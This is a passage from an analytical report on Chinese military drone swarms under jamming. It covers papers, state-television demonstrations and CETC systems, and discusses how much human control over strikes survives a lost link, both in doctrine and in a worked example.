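The software sets z between 0 and 1 at every step. A smaller z keeps more of the old memory, which is useful when a target disappears behind a hill. If z stays at 0.1, about 35 per cent of the old memory remains after ten steps. The drone can therefore continue towards a target it no longer detects, but its estimate of the target's position becomes less reliable as the target moves.

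Zhang and colleagues tested HG-STR in a simulated mission to search several areas and attack targets there. They report a task completion rate 37.14 per cent higher than that of a conventional rule-based program. The figure could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If HG-STR completed 96 per cent of its tasks, the rule-based program completed 70 per cent on the first reading and 59 per cent on the second.

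They also compared HG-STR with a program that optimises the plan for the whole swarm. HG-STR made each decision in milliseconds instead of seconds, but they claim no advantage in plan quality in the abstract, so the slower program's plans may have been as good or better. This time saving matters most for fast aircraft. During a two-second calculation, a drone flying at 50 m/s covers 100 m and a missile at 1,000 m/s covers 2 km. The paper appeared in a special issue on intelligent high-speed aircraft.

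The result most relevant to jamming is a 94 per cent mission success rate when the drones' communication radius was so short that the swarm was barely connected. DroneXL, a drone news site, reported that the researchers claimed a 100 per cent kill rate at speeds relevant to combat, but the abstract gives only the 94 per cent figure. Both figures could be correct if the swarm destroyed every target under easier conditions.

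The abstract also does not state the number of trials, and a perfect score means little without it. If there were no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and with only ten runs it could be as high as about 26 per cent. DroneXL itself advised heavy scepticism about the figure and considered the resistance to jamming more important.

Even that resistance is less certain than DroneXL suggests. The abstract gives no number of drones and describes no jammer. It describes the poor link as a short communication radius, but jamming would change the usable radius during the flight. In the earlier example of a 1-watt drone and a 100-watt jammer, the drone's signal is as strong as the jamming at 500 m if the jammer is 5 km away, but only at 100 m if it is 1 km away. A swarm flying towards a jammer would therefore lose more of its network as it got closer.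 A swarm that performs well at a constant short radius might still fail if its network collapsed in the last minute of the approach.

The abstract mentions no operator either. The simulated swarm makes its own decisions from the start, so the test doesn't show what happens when supervised drones suddenly have to act without an operator.

HG-STR also does not test target recognition, the hardest premise of the full argument. Its graph contains objects already classed as targets, and the abstract describes no method for telling a radar from a decoy or a military truck from a civilian one. DroneXL lists deception and the presence of civilians among the factors that could make the system perform worse in combat. DroneXL also describes graph points for radar sites, terrain and jammers, but the abstract names only drones, moving targets and search areas. DroneXL may therefore overstate what the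 software does when it describes drones that understand a forest as concealment.

### Autonomous strikes in technical papers

Chen and Stewart (2025) found that none of the swarm papers they surveyed specifically described autonomous kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks that a swarm decides on and carries out by itself. HG-STR makes that finding harder to apply to research from 2026. The paper has "strike" in its title, and its software chooses between objects and decides what to commit to each. The process described in the abstract includes no human approval.

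The decision was made in a simulation, and the abstract doesn't specify whether such an output would go directly to a warhead or to an officer who has to approve it. The paper also comes from outside the PLA, so it doesn't show what the armed forces have decided to use.

Earlier research also came close to describing such strikes. In 2024, Xue and colleagues listed surprise attacks and strikes on terrorist organisations among the uses of swarms, and their formula included the probability of destroying a target. They credited a method by Deng and colleagues with reducing the risk that reconnaissance and strike tasks will fail. Whether such work contradicts Chen and Stewart depends on how strictly one reads the word "specifically". An algorithm that divides targets among drones could guide an attack, but a paper about it may not discuss warheads or the conditions for firing them. If "specifically"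 requires those details, the finding could still hold, and HG-STR might not be an exception.

Some recent work has closer military connections. *A multi-UAV cooperative air combat decision-making method* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2025) is about how several drones should fight in the air. The researchers' affiliations include Northwestern Polytechnical, the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute of the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC, and the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which outside analysts generally regard as part of the PLA. A program that chooses manoeuvres in air combat may still leave the decision to fire to a human.

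Liu Jinjie and colleagues (2026) simulate a swarm that fights for control of the radio spectrum. Its drones have only a partial view of the situation and communicate through a central point in a star-shaped network. The software uses memory to infer what the drones cannot observe and to predict the opponent's strategy. It did better than the comparison methods at gaining electromagnetic superiority and avoiding frequency conflicts. This is a form of autonomous attack, but not a kinetic strike, and the network is vulnerable to the loss of its central point.

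Similar methods appear in civilian research. *Hierarchical Graph-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of collision avoidance from Northwestern Polytechnical University and Yan'an University, deals with links that are delayed, degraded or intermittently unavailable. Its stated uses are inspection, emergency response, environmental monitoring and support for search and rescue. Counting every Chinese paper on swarms with broken links as weapons research would therefore overestimate the military effort.

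The strongest challenge to Chen and Stewart comes from analysts who study PLA-linked research. *Machines in the Alleyways*, an article in *The Diplomat*, examines work on lethal autonomous swarms for urban warfare, particularly in a conflict over Taiwan. According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the PLA wants to delegate battlefield decisions to AI, which would allow strikes with minimal human oversight. If the underlying papers describe strikes in those terms, they contradict the survey's finding more clearly than HG-STR does. But "lethal" and "minimal human oversight" may be the analysts' words for what the Chinese engineers call target assignment or autonomous decision-making.

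## Public demonstrations and exercises

Chinese state television has shown several large swarms in flight, and has twice broadcast claims that a swarm kept working under jamming. Coverage of these broadcasts tends to merge four abilities:

- resisting jamming, so that the links keep working
- replanning a route when jamming gets through
- coordinating without an operator
- attacking without an operator

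Coordination between drones and independence from an operator are easy to tell apart in practice. A swarm with excellent radios may be unable to function without its operator, and Russia's Shaheds attack without an operator although they don't coordinate at all. The difference is harder to see on television, because a camera can't film a radio link failing and viewers have to rely on the narrator for everything about jamming.

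### The January 2026 broadcast

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes CCTV as saying that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. The footage showed researchers following the live status of several drones on a screen. CCTV said each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack.

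The claim that one soldier can control 200 drones doesn't mean that one soldier did so, and there was more than one person at the screen, all of them researchers. DroneXL points out that controlling a swarm from one screen usually means setting objectives and watching automated processes. Nobody could take over 200 flight paths if the automation failed. CETC had already flown a swarm of 200 drones in November 2017, after flying 119 that June, according to Janes.

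The claim about jamming came from Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at the university, who told CCTV that the team had developed an anti-jamming algorithm and tested it under electromagnetic interference. According to Xiang, drones with the algorithm could plan their own flight paths during interference and keep searching an area together. Xiang's reported remarks about interference don't mention an attack or specify which link was affected. If the interference blocked only satellite navigation, the drones might have had to replan while the operator was still connected.

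A live status display also means that at least some drones were sending data to the ground when CCTV filmed the display. The team may have flown with the link cut at other times, but the reported footage does not show this.

Tom's Hardware, a technology site, said in a headline that the drones cooperate even after losing communication with their operator. That is a reasonable guess about software that runs on board each drone, but Xiang is not quoted as saying it. None of this coverage establishes that the flight with more than 200 drones was the one that faced interference.

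### The same team's test in 2023

The January broadcast's explicit claim about jamming is much the same as one Xiang made on CCTV in the summer of 2023, in a documentary for the PLA's 96th anniversary. DroneXL nevertheless thinks this claim sets the broadcast apart from earlier Chinese demonstrations. Global Times' *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (2023) gives more detail about the 2023 test than any 2026 report gives about the later one.

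The swarm consisted of dozens of medium-sized fixed-wing drones of different types, some of which could take off vertically. One by one, they lost their communication and navigation links with the ground control station, then restored them using anti-jamming algorithms on other drones in the swarm. The swarm then planned its own route, searched a wide area and guided loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target, to destroy what it had found.

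The swarm reportedly repaired its links before it searched and attacked. The test is therefore evidence that a swarm can restore contact with its operator, which is the weak version of the argument for autonomy, but not that it can attack without an operator. Global Times does not report what the people at the ground station did once the links returned, so they may have approved the attack or only watched it.

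Losing contact with the drones one at a time also makes the problem easier, since any drone still in contact can pass messages to the rest. If jamming had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of 30 drones, independently of the others, the chance that at least one could still reach the operator would be about 96 per cent. But a strong jammer near a tight formation would probably block most of the drones at once, including the one that would have served as the relay.

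The two broadcasts may describe the same test. In 2023 the team said its drones had learned from millions of offline simulations and hundreds of real flights, and CCTV's 2026 account also described combining offline simulators with real flights. The test described in 2023 has no public date. In 2026 Xiang could have been referring to that test or to a newer one with more drones, so it would be unwise to count the second broadcast as independent confirmation of the first.

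### CETC's truck-launched swarms

In October 2020 CETC released footage of a drone launcher on a modified six-wheeled Dongfeng Mengshi armoured vehicle. Janes reported that the drones formed a small swarm and made a simulated attack on a mock target while sending pictures back to the operator. The operator therefore had a working link. CNA describes a vehicle that launched 48 drones in the 2020 tests, as well as a drop from a helicopter. The tests mainly demonstrated getting many drones into the air quickly, and Janes does not mention jamming in its account of them.

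CETC's more recent Atlas system has a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), published on 25 March, describes a test in which the system identified a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets, launched its drones and hit it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, announced on camera that the swarm had identified the vehicle autonomously and that an "autonomous strike" would follow.

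This test came closer than any other on Chinese television to showing an attack without an operator, but CCTV did film an operator at work. Zhang talked viewers through live video from a drone as it closed on the target, so the video link held for most of the approach. In CCTV's account, the system picked out the command vehicle before it opened the launcher, so a human would have had time to approve the target. CCTV does not report whether anyone did, and it mentions no jamming.

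One hit is also weak evidence that the software can recognise a target, because a system choosing at random among three targets would be right a third of the time. Five correct choices in a row, with the targets moved between runs, would be much more convincing, since the probability of that happening by chance is only 1 in 243.

The launcher releases one drone every three seconds, so a full load of 48 takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. Tom's Hardware gives the drones a top speed of 100 km/h. At that speed, the first drone would be almost 4 km ahead when the last one launched, unless it circled and waited. The drones would have to communicate over that distance or wait to link up until the swarm had assembled. CETC says one person can control 96 drones, which would fill two launchers.

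Some of the equipment suggests that CETC expects its drones to stay connected. Tom's Hardware lists communication relays among the loads they can carry, and CCTV says that electronic warfare drones can fly ahead of the attack drones to suppress the enemy. The relays and jammers are meant to help the swarm keep use of the spectrum, but they don't show what the drones can do if they lose it.

The CETC engineers who promised that the drones would complete their mission without a signal also said that the drones "operate entirely on their own without human controls". The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that similar claims from China's civilian drone sector make this somewhat more credible. This support is weak because civilian firms have the same reason to exaggerate. One of the institute's examples is Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a small company that advertises a vision module with "autonomous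 target recognition" and which the institute thinks is probably seeking PLA contracts.

### A competition without operators

The strictest public requirements for autonomy are also among the oldest. On 14 May 2018 CETC announced a swarm competition for that June, and dozens of teams had already signed up. Ma Jun (2018), in *China's Fixed-Wing Drone Swarm Sets Another Record*, reported that the rules prohibited any human intervention from take-off to landing. They also barred satellite navigation, so the drones had to sense their surroundings and avoid each other by themselves. There were three events:

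- **A race in close formation.** The drones had to fly through four gates that the organisers had placed at random. Teams scored more for bringing more drones through, faster and closer together.
- **Search and attack.** The drones had to find, identify and locate real and false targets in a set area, then hit the real ones. Hitting a false one cost points.
- **Recovery and refuelling.** The drones had to dock in turn with a lead aircraft in flight.

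The search-and-attack event required coordination and attack without an operator, and it penalised mistakes, which no later broadcast is reported to have done. The rules show only what CETC wanted teams to attempt, because Ma's report was written before the competition and contains no results.

The rules did not include a jammer either. The bans on satellite navigation and human intervention each imitated an effect of jamming, but nothing interfered with the links between drones. A team could therefore have done well with a swarm that would fail if those links were attacked. The air force's 2024 competition, by contrast, combined decoys with jamming.

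Ma wrote that air force projects would give priority to the winning technology. The competition is therefore some evidence of the service's interests, though a procurement preference falls far short of permission to attack without a human.

### What the footage leaves unproven

| Event | Resisting jamming | Replanning when jammed | Coordinating without an operator | Attacking without an operator |
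|---|---|---|---|---|
| CETC competition, 2018 | Not in the rules | Not in the rules | Required | Required |
| CETC launcher, 2020 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Operator connected | Simulated attack, operator connected |
| University test, shown in 2023 | Described | Described, after links returned | Described, until links returned | Not claimed |
| University test, shown in 2026 | Described | Described | Not specified | Not claimed |
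| Atlas, March 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Operator connected | Announced, operator connected |
| CETC engineers' statement, 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Claimed | Implied by "complete the mission" |

None of the entries describes a public demonstration, under jamming, of the ability in its column. The testers would have to publish data to support each description, and the data needed differs from entry to entry.

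Judging a drone's resistance to jamming requires the power of both the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and the distance of each from the drone. In the earlier worked example, the jamming was 30 dB stronger than the signal from an operator 50 km away. On a test range the operator might be only 5 km away, which cuts the jammer's advantage to 10 dB. If the jammer also transmits at 1 watt instead of 100, the operator's signal is 10 dB stronger than the jamming. A spokesman could truthfully describe a test in any of these three conditions as a test under electromagnetic interference.

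According to DroneXL, the January demonstration almost certainly took place in clear weather over ground mapped in advance. If so, the drones may have needed to do little more than return to a stored route. To demonstrate replanning, the team could fly the same search with the algorithm on and off, put the jammers in places the software had not planned for, and compare how much ground the drones covered.

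Coordination without an operator is the easiest of the four to test, because the testers only have to switch off the ground transmitter. They could then count how often two drones searched the same ground or went after the same target. Jamming the links between drones in a second set of flights would show how much the coordination depended on those links.

The most useful record for attacks would be a log of whether and when a human approved each one. The tests would also need to include decoys and civilian vehicles, and to be repeated many times, because even 20 attacks without a mistake would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent.

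### Evidence of fielding

Janes reported in October 2020 that the Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology* expected the vehicle-mounted launcher to enter PLA service soon. The launcher appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, and an improved version followed in 2024. But when CCTV showed the system's first "full-process" demonstration in March 2026, the setting was a test range and the guide was an engineer. One would expect this of a product that has not yet been widely adopted, though some units may already have the system, since the PLA doesn't have to publicize it.

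In September 2026, CETC's research institute wrote that China was speeding up its move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment, according to a summary in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). The institute called swarms of identical drones mature and said they could recover by themselves from losses, broken communications and interference. It said swarms that mix different kinds of vehicle across air, land and sea still had trouble in denied environments. The 2023 university test also used a mixed swarm, but it consisted only of aircraft, so the two accounts are compatible.

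The institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and it complained of hype and duplicated projects. It also listed resistance to jamming among the priorities for further research and asked for more realistic drills. These criticisms are more credible than the institute's claim of maturity, because a seller has little reason to invent such shortcomings.

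Exercises by ordinary units could eventually provide better evidence than company footage. A brigade of the 73rd Group Army, which is stationed opposite Taiwan, held a landing exercise in July 2021. Such exercises can show what equipment troops have received, but they provide evidence about lost links only if someone jams the drones.

A brigade of the 75th Group Army practised defending against a drone swarm in a drill that CCTV aired on 4 October 2026. Feng (2026), in *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*, reports that radar detected a dense swarm approaching at very low altitude. The brigade used lasers to dazzle the drones and microwaves to disrupt their formation, then sent interceptor drones after those that broke through and fired anti-aircraft guns at the rest. CCTV did not explain whether or how the target drones could coordinate,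 so the drill does not show how a swarm like Xiang's would have fared against the same brigade.

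## What a commander decides before launch when the link may fail

Before launching a swarm, a commander has to decide how closely people will control it while the operator link works and what the drones will do if the link fails. Chinese authors have written a good deal about the first decision but much less about the second, although the second determines whether jamming stops an attack or only prevents people from supervising it.

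### Control in, on and outside the loop

Li Jiafu, who argued for autonomous swarms in *China Military Science* in 2018, divides drone control into three categories. The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

- With a human in the loop, a person controls the drone remotely throughout.
- With a human on the loop, the drone follows set instructions while a person supervises and intervenes when needed, including for strikes.
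- With a human outside the loop, the drone carries out the task according to its own reading of the commander's intent.

Losing the operator link causes the most trouble for on-the-loop control. The drones can keep flying and searching without constant commands, but a strike requires a person, who can intervene only over the link. A swarm that has lost the link must therefore either hold off attacking or act on authority it already has.

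How hard that choice is depends on what "intervenes" means. If a person has to approve each strike, silence from the operator prevents the attack, but if the person can only stop a strike, the attack goes ahead. The two arrangements can look identical on an operator's screen until the link fails. English-language writers usually mean the power to stop a strike when they put a human "on the loop". Li's wording leans towards approval, since it treats a strike as an occasion for human intervention, but it doesn't specify what happens if the operator is silent.

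The categories also don't clearly cover a drone that loses its link and then hits a bridge whose coordinates a person chose before launch. Nobody is supervising the drone at that point, and it isn't interpreting anyone's intent.

Hua Ji (2023) instead describes human-machine operations as passing through three stages. Similar schemes are common in Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare. In the version that Wu Mingxi, a weapons scientist at NORINCO, published in 2021, people at first do most of the fighting with help from machines. Machines then take over most of it, under limited but still critical human control. In the last stage, people write the rules and design the operation in advance, including how the machines should behave in different conditions, and rarely intervene once the machines have begun to carry it out.

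Wu's last stage is close to pre-mission authorization, but in Wu's account people step back as the machines improve. Jamming can cut off the operator of a swarm whose software is only good enough for Wu's first or second stage, leaving the swarm to rely on its rules alone years before anyone intended.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 articles published in Chinese party, state and military media between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers wanted people to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, with only limited control of machines at the tactical level. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely. A contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) warned that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear. "Limited control" could mean approving a mission beforehand or loosely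 supervising many drones by radio, and the survey doesn't show which the writers preferred.

*The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarises two *PLA Daily* essays. One predicts that technology will push armed forces towards on-the-loop command systems. In the other, a researcher at the PLA's Naval Research Academy argues that people will remain integral to developing the technology, and to planning and carrying out uncrewed operations. Development and most of the planning are over by launch, so a commander who loses the link has already made many of the decisions the researcher means. The summary doesn't connect the researcher's argument with jamming.

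### Five things the drones can do

Lost-link behaviours differ in how much of a human decision survives the loss of the link.

| Behaviour | Human judgement it preserves | Judgement it gives up | Chinese sources that describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | No attack without supervision | None about attack | Liu and colleagues' simulation, for jammed drones |
| Wait | No attack until contact is restored | None, if the wait has a limit | The university test shown in 2023 comes close |
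| Abort | No attack on this mission | None about attack | None of those discussed so far |
| Strike an approved fixed target | Choice of the particular target | Whether the attack is still right at the moment of impact | Zhang Yuantao and colleagues, 2019 |
| Search for an approved type of target | Choice of the type, area and time | Which object to attack | Luo and colleagues, 2019; Zhao and Su, 2024 |

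Only some of these sources treat the behaviour as a response to a lost link. Luo and colleagues wanted it for other reasons, as did Zhao and Su. The drones in the university test restored their links before they attacked, which resembles waiting, but the reports don't show that the test's designers had forbidden them to attack alone.

A drone that loses its link may need to fly only part of the way back to regain contact. In the earlier worked example, the jamming was 30 dB stronger than the operator's signal at a drone 5 km from the jammer and 50 km from the operator. If coding gives the link 20 dB of protection, the operator's signal matches the jamming, after counting that protection, once the drone has pulled back about 8 km. At 50 m/s that takes less than three minutes. One drone could carry back pictures of a target, get an answer and rejoin the others within about six minutes, while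 they kept the target in view. A human would still make the decision, with a modest delay, as long as the target stayed put or the remaining drones could follow it.

Waiting suits loitering munitions because they are built to circle. Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, list weak connectivity and weak onboard computing among the conditions such swarms must cope with in combat. A weak link may still carry a one-word approval. But a ground-based jammer can usually run longer than a small drone can fly, and circling near air defences gives them more time to shoot.

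Aborting is the safest choice for anyone on the ground, but a commander's main objection is that an enemy who learns that the drones give up when they lose contact can stop an attack by jamming alone. If jamming breaks the link in six attacks out of ten, a swarm that always aborts will complete at most four, however good its navigation and weapons are. Returning home has the same drawback, and the drones may also lead the enemy to the launch site.

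A strike on an approved fixed target avoids this problem while preserving a good deal of human judgement. Zhang Yuantao and colleagues (2019) describe saturation attacks on predetermined targets. Before launch, a person can study images of each target, choose the weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The drones can follow a timetable to arrive together without communicating. Zhao and Lü still see a use for this older form of coordination, in which each unit enters its part of the battlefield at a planned time and works fairly independently.

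If the link fails, the commander can no longer react to changes at the target. A runway will look much the same half an hour later. A bridge is just as easy to find, but the traffic on it changes from minute to minute, and an operator with live video might wait thirty seconds to let a bus cross.

When a swarm searches for an approved type of target, its software decides which vehicles fit the description. Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A weapon meant to go further needed a special review by senior officials. China has no comparable public rule, so an outside reader cannot tell whether a PLA swarm would be allowed to select new targets after losing its link. For example,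 Wang and Yan write that the remaining drones should continue the attack after a link fails, which could mean striking known targets or searching for new ones.

### Writing an order that software can follow

An officer ordered to "destroy the radars around the port" will fill in much that the order leaves out. The officer won't chase a radar into the next country, and will probably report back if the port turns out to be full of refugees. A swarm has only what people have put into its software and orders.

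Zhao and Lü want a control system to recognise what a commander intends, turn it into instructions that uncrewed platforms can recognise, and send each platform the ones it needs. The mission would have defined start and end states, with constraints on what happens in between. Their subject is manned-unmanned teaming, in which a person nearby can correct a drone that misinterprets an instruction. Without a link, someone has to catch any misinterpretation before launch.

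Some Chinese writers on swarms argue that armed forces must rewrite their orders in machine-readable form and rebuild their command procedures to match. That would be a large change for a headquarters, because staff officers would have to turn phrases such as "around the port" into numbers, and someone would have to test the result against cases the commander had not thought of.

For a swarm that may have to search for targets and attack them alone, the order needs at least five things.

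| What the order fixes | A form software can use | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Radar and launcher models, with their shapes and radio signals | A decoy can match the description |
| Area | Coordinates of the boundary and of any protected places inside it | A drone can be wrong about its own position |
| Time limit | The clock time at which authority ends | The situation can change earlier |
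| Confidence threshold | The lowest recognition score that permits an attack | Scores may be less reliable than they were in tests |
| Abort conditions | Events the drones can detect, such as a large navigation error | The drones cannot detect a ceasefire |

The time limit is the easiest of these to enforce because it needs no outside signal. A cheap quartz clock accurate to ten parts per million drifts by only 24 thousandths of a second in 40 minutes. The boundary is less dependable because it relies on the drones' estimates of their own positions. If those may be off by 500 m, a commander who wants every attack to fall inside a 10 by 10 km box has to program a 9 by 9 km box, which is 19 per cent smaller in area. An error of 1.8 km, which a drone relying on its inertial sensors might build up in ten minutes, would shrink the usable box to about 41 km².

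A confidence threshold is hard to interpret because the share of vehicles with a given score that are real targets depends on the mix of vehicles in the area. Suppose that 95 per cent of the vehicles that scored 0.95 in testing were real radars. On a road with far more lorries and fewer radars than in the tests, a smaller share of the vehicles with that score will be radars, even though the software works the same way. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the drones will also miss more real targets.

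A deeper limitation of abort conditions is that many of the best reasons for calling off an attack are events elsewhere that the drones may not be able to detect, such as an enemy agreeing to surrender or friendly troops advancing faster than planned. A designer could make the drones' authority to attack lapse unless the operator renews it every few minutes, but then a jammer could end the attack, just as it could with a swarm that aborts when it loses its link. A one-way "stop" message may be a better compromise because it can be short enough to get through a good deal of jamming, although the operator could not confirm that the drones had received it.

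The order also has to allow for a swarm that reorganises itself. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* presents a method for combat units whose command structure may break down. Software decides how many groups to form and which units belong in each, then auctions the tasks, first among the groups and then within them. Afterwards the units can reassign or exchange tasks to improve the result. Because the assignments a commander approves before launch may change, it makes more sense to attach authority to targets and areas than to particular drones.

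A commander who limits the number of attacks also needs to plan for a lost link. Suppose an order allows six attacks, and jamming splits the swarm into two groups that cannot communicate. If each group counts only its own attacks, the total could reach twelve. The commander can prevent this by authorising six of the drones to make one attack each. But then a group with two of those drones may find five radars, while the group with the other four finds none.

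Some choices, such as the mix of drone types in a swarm, are final at launch even if the link never fails. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who work at a rocket design institute in Beijing, outside the PLA, raise the problem of what proportion of each type to include. Their *Review on Key Technologies of Autonomous Collaboration in Heterogeneous Unmanned System Cluster* adds planning before the mission to the usual list of technical problems for swarms that mix different kinds of vehicle. Suppose a swarm of 20 has to search 100 km² for five radars, and each scout can cover 10 km² in the time available. Four scouts would find two radars on average, leaving 16 attack drones for two targets. Ten scouts would cover the whole area and leave two attack drones for each radar.

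Chinese work on common standards is at an early stage. In September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, issued *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems*, an overall architecture for uncrewed systems that sense, decide and act together. Autonomy is the first heading under its general requirements. Standards from Chinese societies are voluntary, so this one suggests interest among engineers but does not bind the PLA.

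### Plans that change after launch

Chinese writing on swarms leaves some decisions until after launch. As early as 2018, it included a call to move from static advance planning to autonomous control in real time. Zhao and Lü also want software to revise the plan during the mission as threats change. A swarm that can only carry out a fixed plan copes badly with surprises, and jamming makes it harder for people to send a new plan.

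*Research review of UAV swarm mission planning method* (Jia and Wang, 2020) divides planning methods into two types. In top-down planning, software applies logic and rules to the whole mission and gives each drone its part. In bottom-up planning, coordination emerges from the drones' interactions, as in a flock.

A commander can read a top-down plan and object to a particular line, but bottom-up planning may produce no such line. If each of 20 drones can go to any of five targets, there are about 95 trillion possible assignments, and the swarm may switch between them several times a minute. The commander can approve only the drones' rules and limits, then rely on simulations to estimate what the swarm will do.

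Real-time control and prior authorization are compatible as long as the commander sets the limits and leaves the plan within them open. Wider limits make the approval less specific about any particular attack. "These three launchers, at these coordinates" and "any launcher in this province until midnight" are both prior authorizations, but under the second, almost all of the choosing happens after launch.

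### Forty minutes in a ten-kilometre box

The commander's knowledge goes out of date quickly. In an invented example, the order lets a swarm attack mobile air-defence radars inside a 10 by 10 km box for 40 minutes after the swarm arrives. Reconnaissance has found five such radars there. The operator link fails at minute 12, but the swarm is still authorised to attack for another 28 minutes.

A vehicle at 30 km/h can travel 14 km in that time. The diagonal of the box is 14.1 km, so a radar that was in one corner when the link failed could be almost anywhere in the box by the end, or well outside it. A driver starting at the centre could reach the edge in ten minutes. Every bus and lorry the commander saw in the last pictures could have moved just as far.

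If the drones examine 200 vehicles that are not targets, once each, and the software has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a radar, the expected number of misidentifications is 200 × 0.01 = 2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

The share of attacks that go wrong depends on how many radars are still there. If all five remain and the software recognises 90 per cent of them, the swarm will on average find 4.5 radars and mistake two other vehicles for radars, so about 31 per cent of its attacks will be on the wrong target. If four of the radars have driven away, it will find 0.9 on average, and the share of wrong attacks rises to 69 per cent. If all five have gone, every attack will be a mistake. The software and its threshold are the same in all three situations, and the swarm has no direct way to distinguish between them.

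Requiring two drones to agree before an attack would help less if both ran the same software, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A crane lorry that looks like a radar to one will probably look like a radar to the other, especially if both see it from the same side. If their errors were independent, the expected number of misidentifications would fall from 2 to 0.02, and the number of radars found from 4.5 to about 4.

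The commander could also make authority expire ten minutes after the link fails. At the same pace of searching, the drones would examine about 71 of the 200 vehicles and misidentify 0.7 on average. They would find only 1.6 radars instead of 4.5, so 31 per cent of their choices would still be wrong. A short limit helps mainly because the commander's last information is still fairly fresh, and the radars have had less time to leave and other traffic less time to arrive.

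| Fact | What the commander knew at launch | At minute 12 | At minute 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars in the box | Five, from reconnaissance | The swarm's last report | Unknown |
| Civilian traffic | The usual level for the hour | What the drones had seen so far | Unknown |
| Friendly troops | Their planned positions | Their current positions | Known at headquarters, but not to the swarm |
| Whether the attack is still wanted | Yes | Yes | Known at headquarters, but not to the swarm |

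When the swarm took off, nobody could have known what the traffic would be at minute 30. If an evacuation began as the link failed and brought an extra five vehicles into the box every minute, the drones would meet 140 extra vehicles by the end, and the expected number of misidentifications would rise from 2 to 3.4. The last two rows differ because headquarters may know by minute 30 that its own infantry has entered the box, but it can't tell the drones without a link.

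With a working link, one person could have supervised this attack comfortably. The software raises about six or seven alarms in 28 minutes, roughly one every four minutes, and only those need a human decision. Even a very poor link might be enough. At the lowest data rate in the flight test by CETC's 54th Research Institute, a compressed picture takes about 12 seconds to send, so pictures for all the alarms would take less than a minute and a half in total. The only reason to let the software choose alone in this case is the complete loss of the link, not speed or numbers. A commander who could keep even a narrow channel open would not have to accept the two expected mistakes.

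The law of armed conflict also assumes that somebody can still change the decision. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. After minute 12, this might become apparent only to people who cannot stop the drones, or to nobody. China also belongs to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained", according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). A commander who signs the order for the box remains responsible for what follows, but it is much more doubtful that signing it amounts to a decision about the crane lorry.

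### What Chinese authors say about authority given beforehand

The plain Chinese terms for prior authorization are 预先授权 and 事先授权. A related term, 任务式指挥, means mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. No well-known PLA text applies any of these terms to swarms, but one may well exist, since many PLA publications are hard to obtain abroad.

Comparing this to mission command would in any case overstate what the swarm can do. Mission command works because a subordinate who finds that an order no longer serves its purpose can do something else. Li's concept of the human outside the loop assumes that a drone has a similar ability because it can infer the commander's intent. The swarm in the box has a list of vehicle types and a deadline, but it cannot work out why the commander wanted the radars destroyed.

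Zhao and Su make the most explicit statement of pre-mission authorization, writing in the navy's newspaper that uncrewed systems can act on authority given beforehand. However, they are discussing intelligent uncrewed systems in general, and the reason they give is delay rather than a lost link. Luo and colleagues describe a swarm that fights as people programmed it before launch, and Zhang Yuantao and colleagues describe predetermined targets. Both accounts imply prior approval without discussing who gives it.

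Zhao and Lü cite with approval a foreign system that lets one air mission commander manage several drones and alerts the commander when the mission reaches a key decision point. If the link is down at that moment, the alert can't reach the commander, and Zhao and Lü don't discuss what the drones should do next.

The claim that jamming will move human control from the flight to the planning stage is mostly an inference by outside readers. They combine the prior authority described by Zhao and Su with the broken links in Wang and Yan's essay. This is reasonable, because a swarm that attacks without a link must have got its authority from somewhere. But Wang and Yan don't say who would have approved the attack, or when, and Zhao and Su's argument doesn't rely on jamming.

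## Chinese arguments for keeping a human decision on attack

Several of the essays in favour of autonomous swarms appeared in *PLA Daily*, but other writers in the same newspaper have insisted for years that a human commander must make the final decision, however much AI the commander uses. They usually argue that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and found that the number explicitly giving commanders the final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

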